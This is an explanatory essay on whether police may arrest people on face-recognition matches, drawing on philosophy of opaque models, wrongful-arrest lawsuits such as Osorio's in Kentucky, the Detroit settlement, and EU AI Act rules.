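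In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software wrongly matched a customer, Jason Killinger, with someone the casino had banned, and a police officer arrested Killinger. An expert hired by Killinger's lawyers argues that the arrest would have violated Nevada law even if the match had been correct, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. A match can at most identify a person, and whether to arrest them also depends on what they have done and what the law allows.

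### Why reliability does not settle the matter

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a network's output. They deny that it can justify decisions with serious consequences for people:

1. Such a decision needs a moral justification as well as a well-founded belief.
2. A moral justification requires that the person affected can contest the decision and that somebody is accountable for it.
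3. The reliability of an opaque model provides neither.
4. Anyone who uses an opaque model for such decisions therefore has to surround its output with human procedures that do provide them.

They call these procedures a moral "wrapper". The second premise comes from existing practice in law, medicine and banking, where regulations and institutions give people at least a formal right to redress. Their main example of what goes wrong without a wrapper is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to be arrested again. A prisoner cannot tell the program about extenuating circumstances. COMPAS may predict fairly well how many of 10,000 similar prisoners the police will rearrest, but it cannot give a reason why this prisoner would be one of them.

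The third premise is also true of a face match, but it matters less there. A driver cannot argue with a breathalyser either, but can ask for a blood test and the machine's maintenance records. A match also concerns something that has already happened, so a wrongly matched man can refute it with a time card from work, whereas nobody can produce evidence today of what a prisoner will do next year. Good procedures can therefore do more for the man than for the prisoner, provided that somebody checks the time card before arresting him. Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in custody despite having time cards.

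### Sensitive settings and the cost of refusing

According to Ross's summary of his 2019 paper, the philosopher Scott Robbins would rule out opaque systems in "morally sensitive" contexts such as sentencing, predictive policing and medical diagnosis. Robbins would allow them where little is at stake and in some more serious but "neutral" contexts. He argues that we must make sure morally sensitive decisions are not based on inappropriate considerations, such as a loan applicant's race, and that we cannot do this if nobody can say what the decisions are based on.

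A face-recognition network could respond to something inappropriate, such as a beard or a pair of glasses. But testers measured the effect of beards, and the differences between demographic groups, without explaining any single match, so Robbins's reason supports thorough testing at least as strongly as it supports explanation.

Robbins also sees a problem with asking for explainable machine learning. To check an explanation, people must already know which considerations should decide the case, and if they know that, they could write an ordinary program instead. This may be true of loan decisions, but nobody has an ordinary program that recognizes faces as well as a network does.

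Ross agrees that the stakes matter, and would apply special scrutiny even more widely, to any setting where decisions can substantially affect people's welfare, such as global food production. But opaque systems can do the most good in those settings, and the speed and capacity to handle huge amounts of data that make them useful also make them opaque. The more we insist on understanding a system before using it, the fewer of these benefits we get. People already rely on hurricane forecasts they could not explain when deciding whether to leave their homes.

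This is a good argument for letting police search for leads, since without face recognition they would fail to find some offenders and missing people. It is a much weaker argument for arresting people on a match alone, because police who refuse to do that can still investigate the lead. The hurricane example also differs in who bears the risk. People who evacuate because of a mistaken forecast lose a weekend, but the forecast was meant to protect them. When police arrest the wrong man, he is harmed by a policy whose benefits, if any, go to the public.

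### From holiday photographs to an arrest

The same network could perform all the tasks in this table.

| Use | If the match is wrong | How the person affected can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting holiday photographs | An aunt appears in her sister's album | Move the picture |
| Unlocking a phone | The owner is locked out, or a stranger gets in | Enter the passcode; a stranger's access may go unnoticed |
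| Passing a border gate | A traveller waits, or an impostor enters | Show the passport to an officer |
| Following a police lead | A detective looks into an innocent person's life | Often impossible, because the person does not know |
| Making an arrest | The person may lose weeks of freedom, a job or a home | Through a lawyer or a court, usually after the harm |

A photo album that sometimes gets a face wrong needs no justification. A phone's owner chose the face lock and bears most of the risk. Travellers have less choice, but the officer at the desk can correct a wrong rejection within minutes, so good tests and a staffed desk are enough. A police lead does little harm to most people, but it still needs a lawful search and an accurate record because the person investigated cannot object and the lead may result in an arrest.

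A simple calculation explains part of the difference. Suppose that arresting the right man does an amount of good *B*, and arresting the wrong one does an amount of harm *H*. If the match has a probability *p* of being right, the arrest does more good than harm on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means that *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm is nine times the good, *p* has to exceed 90%. In the earlier invented search of 10,000 faces, about 98% of candidates were the right person, so by this calculation police could arrest every candidate. About 20 of every thousand people arrested this way would be innocent.

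The calculation compares only arresting the man now with leaving him alone, but an officer can usually phone his employer first. The call takes little effort and could spare most of the 20. So even someone who cares only about good and bad results should want police to check before they arrest, except in emergencies. An officer who gets a live alert for a man with a history of stabbings has no time for phone calls, but can still stop him and ask who he is.

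Police may look for evidence besides the match and find none. They sometimes arrest people on the word of one stranger, who may well be right less often than a match that is correct 98% of the time. A rule against arresting on a match alone therefore needs some reason besides accuracy. One is that a witness saw the crime, can answer questions about it and can be punished for lying. Another is that police seldom know how often a match is correct, which depends on how often the person sought is in the gallery. If a force collected those figures, only the first reason would remain.

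### The right to an explanation

Kate Vredenburgh argues in a 2022 paper that people have a right to explanation because they need to be able to look after their own interests, which she calls informed self-advocacy. According to Huang and Grote, this includes planning one's life under rules one understands and contesting decisions that have gone wrong.

Huang and Grote also set out the objections to the right. Some critics say it would require more openness from algorithms than anyone expects from public services, companies or even good scientific practice. Others doubt that the available explanations would help, because they can miss what made the difference, and because laypeople would need statistical training and knowledge of the field to interpret them. Still others accept the right but think self-advocacy alone is too weak a foundation for it.

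The first two objections are strong against a right to have the network explained, but they have little force against a right to hear the detective's reasons. A man in a police cell could do nothing with being told that two lists of 128 numbers lie a certain distance apart. But if police tell him they think he sold a stolen car in a certain car park on a certain afternoon, because software picked out his photograph and a witness agreed, he can reply without knowing any statistics. He can say where he was and ask how the witness came to see his picture. Police have long had to give reasons of this kind.

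Huang and Grote argue that developers and authorities have to show that a model is reliable overall, while a person contesting a particular decision has to find the error in it. That division of the burden of proof may be tolerable for a rejected loan application. But the police need grounds for an arrest, so an arrested man should not have to discover what went wrong in a search he never saw.

### What an arrested person is owed

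Giving suspects reasons they can answer does little good if nobody passes their answers on. Robert Dillon told police that he had been far from the crime. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit alleges that police left this denial out of their warrant application. If so, the judge responsible for checking their reasoning never saw the best evidence against it. Suspects must be able to contest a match before arrest where that is practical, and otherwise within hours, in front of someone who can order their release.

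Police also have to weigh what the person says and shows them. Killinger was carrying valid identification in his own name, but the officer wondered whether somebody at Nevada's motor vehicle department had conspired to give him a false identity, and arrested him. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer has since testified that he should never have made the arrest, because a match needs corroboration and there was none.

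The officer could have seen this from a rough calculation. The casino's security director put false positives at around 10%, and a former guard put them closer to 50%. If the director's figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, the alert alone made the odds nine to one that Killinger was the banned man. Suppose, generously, that one banned man in a hundred carries convincing official documents in another name, while innocent customers nearly always carry genuine ones. Killinger's documents were then about a hundred times as likely if he was innocent. That lowers the odds that he was the banned man to 0.09 to one, a chance of about 8%. With the guard's figure, the chance is about 1%.

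An officer can doubt a suspect's denial, because guilty people lie, but official documents are evidence independent of the network. An officer who dismisses them to protect the match is no longer treating the match as evidence that could be wrong. In February 2024, officers in London stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a live face-recognition alert wrongly matched him to a wanted man. He says they asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he could show who he was. In the United States, Congressman Bennie Thompson said in 2025 that immigration officials had described a match from their phone app, Mobile Fortify, as definitive, and that officers could rely on it even against a birth certificate showing that the person was American. If that is their practice, it would be wrong at any error rate above zero, because the birth certificate is the evidence most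 likely to expose an error.

### Objections that a perfect system would not remove

The objection so far has been that a match may be wrong. Some people would object to police face recognition even if it never made a mistake. The two objections are easy to confuse because campaigners often raise both.

A search can be unlawful even when the match is correct, as a recent ruling on number plates shows. A deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, looked up Melisa Kyle's car in a camera network before he had seen her commit any traffic offence, and received more than 50 records of where she had been across the country. He later stopped her, and police found 91 pounds of methamphetamine. The network had the right car and the suspicion was correct, but Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence in October 2026, as Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma federal judge rules deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches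 violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports. Hill held that the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches and seizures covers "persistent, dragnet-style surveillance" in public.

Better accuracy makes this problem worse, since a network that recognized every face would produce a more complete record of everyone's movements. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* describes a line of legal thought concerned less with privacy than with the power such tools give a government over its citizens. Someone who holds this view will want limits on when police may search. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) proposes a special warrant for face-recognition searches and discusses state laws that already require probable cause or restrict searches to serious crimes. None of these limits protects a person wrongly matched in a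 lawful search, and a rule requiring corroboration does not help people who simply do not want police to track them.

### The Kentucky ruling

On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused, and the man left. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture of him from the security video through face-recognition software, which returned a police photograph and a Facebook profile under another name. For reasons that are not on record, Kilmer decided that the profile belonged to Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the police photograph. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, published by the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, reports that, judging by the images in the court file, Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

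Kilmer swore in his complaint that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. He did not mention face recognition. Based on this complaint, police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in custody until 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

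Osorio sued, and Kilmer asked the court to decide in his favour on the written claims alone. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused in November 2026. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

The first of Kilmer's two main defences was the warrant, which normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest. It does not protect an officer who obtained it with knowingly or recklessly misleading statements if the rest of the application would not have justified an arrest. Meredith found that only the "tools" and the supposed match connected Osorio with the bank, and that the rest of the document described the crime. Kilmer cited an earlier case in which a court excused an officer for failing to verify information from an FBI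 file, but Meredith thought that failing to check the FBI's work was different from failing to check an AI system's result.

The second defence was qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer argued that no court had yet ruled that relying on face recognition alone was unconstitutional. Meredith replied that existing rulings already forbade arrests based on unreliable evidence or recklessly false statements, and that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem anyway. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person he passes on the street. When the answer is yes, the detective applies for a warrant and writes that he used "investigative tools".

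The comparison is unfair to the software but fits the detective. Meredith allowed that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy. The ball's answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 because they do not depend on who is standing there, while a match on a good photograph can be strong evidence. But the detective, like the man with the ball, hands over a judgement that the law assigns to him and checks nothing, so on this reasoning a better algorithm would not have saved Kilmer.

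The ruling came at a stage when Meredith had to treat Osorio's allegations as true. Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, may still win immunity once both sides have produced evidence. The ruling also does not bind other courts, because it comes from a federal trial judge. And the facts were extreme, since the two men looked different and Kilmer concealed how he had found Osorio. A detective who told the court about a match with a close look-alike might get a different ruling.

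### Must police explain, or find more evidence?

American law already requires an explanation of a sort. *Plausible Cause* argues that probable cause has never been about numbers. Police must be able to say why the facts they observed suggest a crime, and a judge must be able to examine what they say. *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* notes that courts have consistently refused to count human estimates of statistical likelihood as suspicion of a particular person, and that AI predictions will make the question harder because their greater accuracy will make them more tempting to accept. In both articles, the explanation has to come from the detective. A detective can provide it without knowing what the embeddings contain, by saying that a man resembles the thief and that his phone was beside the shop at the time.

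A judge can only examine what police disclose. In an Ohio murder case, *State v. Tolbert*, a detective obtained a search warrant after a face-recognition search returned several people. According to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), the detective stated in the application only that police had "received an identification" from an intelligence centre. The defence compared the match to an anonymous tip, which is not enough for probable cause by itself. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, the judge agreed and suppressed the evidence from the search, and the prosecutors appealed.

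Courts have also had to decide what counts as further evidence. In St. Louis, software searched more than 250,000 police photographs for a man whose hood and medical mask hid much of his face, and Christopher Gatlin was among the candidates. The victim had a brain injury and said repeatedly that he could not remember his attackers. He leaned towards another man in the line-up until an officer encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports that Gatlin had spent about 17 months in jail by the time a judge suppressed the identification in February 2024.

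Detroit has the most precise rules on this point. The city agreed to them in June 2024 when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly accused of shoplifting, and paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, Associated Press). Under the terms, which Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* summarizes, police may not hold a line-up based on a match alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up that followed from it. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

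The same article proposes a test for use anywhere, which is to ask what reliable evidence would still connect the person with the crime if the software's suggestion were removed from the file. This quickly exposes cases like Osorio's, where nothing would remain. But requiring the remaining evidence to justify an arrest by itself would be too strict. Suppose that a thief's phone would be recorded near the shop 60% of the time, and an innocent candidate's 1% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 60. In the earlier search of a million faces, the match alone gave odds of 0.475 to one. The phone record raises them to 28.5 to one, a probability of about 97%. Without the match, the phone record would leave about a one in 33,000 chance that this man was the thief. The two weak pieces of evidence are strong together only because the phone's location has nothing to do with the man's face.

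The legal scholar Fan (2025) would require such corroboration before any arrest or conviction, as well as notice and disclosure to the defence before trial. Fan argues that evidence law is better suited to problems of inaccuracy and opacity than the Fourth Amendment, the focus of most of the debate.

### Disclosure, testing and European law

New Jersey already requires disclosure. Francisco Arteaga spent nearly four years in jail fighting a robbery charge after police used face-recognition software to identify him. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that his challenge led to a ruling that police must reveal details of the technology when they have used it in a case. The appeal court's 2023 decision covered details including the software's error rates, the original picture and any edits, and the other candidates. A defence expert can use all of these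 without being able to interpret the network. Arteaga's long detention also shows that a right to disclosure is weak if it takes effect only after an arrest.

In Britain's leading case, Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over live face recognition in Cardiff, and the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020. One reason was that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, an objection that would apply even to a flawless system. Another was that the force had never established, by its own tests or anyone else's, whether the software treated people differently by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data because it considered them a trade secret. The judges did not find that the software was biased, but they held that the company's secrecy, however understandable, did not release the police from their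 own duty to check.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has restricted live face recognition by police in public places. Where the Act allows its use, it forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. The Act's rules for high-risk systems extend the ban on sole reliance to police searches of recorded footage. They also require two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until as late as December 2027.

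EU data protection law also gives people the right to human intervention and "to contest the decision" (quoted in Huang and Grote) when a decision is fully automated. A separate directive governs data used in criminal investigations.

| Rule | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Kentucky ruling | Independent evidence before an arrest |
| Detroit settlement | Independent evidence, excluding a line-up that came from the match |
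| Western Australian police policy | More than a live alert before an arrest |
| AI Act, sole reliance | Something besides the system's output |
| AI Act, double check | Agreement between two human reviewers |
| AI Act, right to explanation | An explanation of the decision and the system's part in it |
| New Jersey ruling | Disclosure to the defence |
| Bridges ruling | Checks for bias by the police force |

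None of these rules requires anyone to explain how a network compared two faces. The AI Act comes closest, but an officer could satisfy it by saying that the software proposed the name and describing what else the police found. The double check is the weakest safeguard in the table, because a close look-alike can fool both checkers. A force could also meet the ban on sole reliance by having an officer glance at the photographs. Detroit's rules prevent this by specifying which evidence does not count.

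### Guidance without legal force

Most places have no rules this specific. Maryland passed a law on police face recognition in 2024, but a lawyer for the ACLU of Maryland complains that it does not specify what investigation must follow a match, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error* (2026). Settlements can compensate people without changing the rules for anyone else, since a payment sets no precedent for other courts. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, paid $200,000 to a man who had spent nearly a week in jail, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports.

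The city of Fargo is now defending itself against Angela Lipps, the grandmother its police had arrested in Tennessee. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city accepts that the arrest may have been wrong but denies that it was illegal. It says its detective did not rely on face recognition alone. It acknowledges that its police had no formal written policy or in-house training on the technology.

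In Osorio's case, the Florence police had a written policy that treated a match as a lead, not as probable cause. Meredith counted the policy against Kilmer because it had put him on notice. Fargo's detective had no such policy. Unless the law itself requires corroboration, officers may be easier to sue if their police force has sensible written rules than if it has none.
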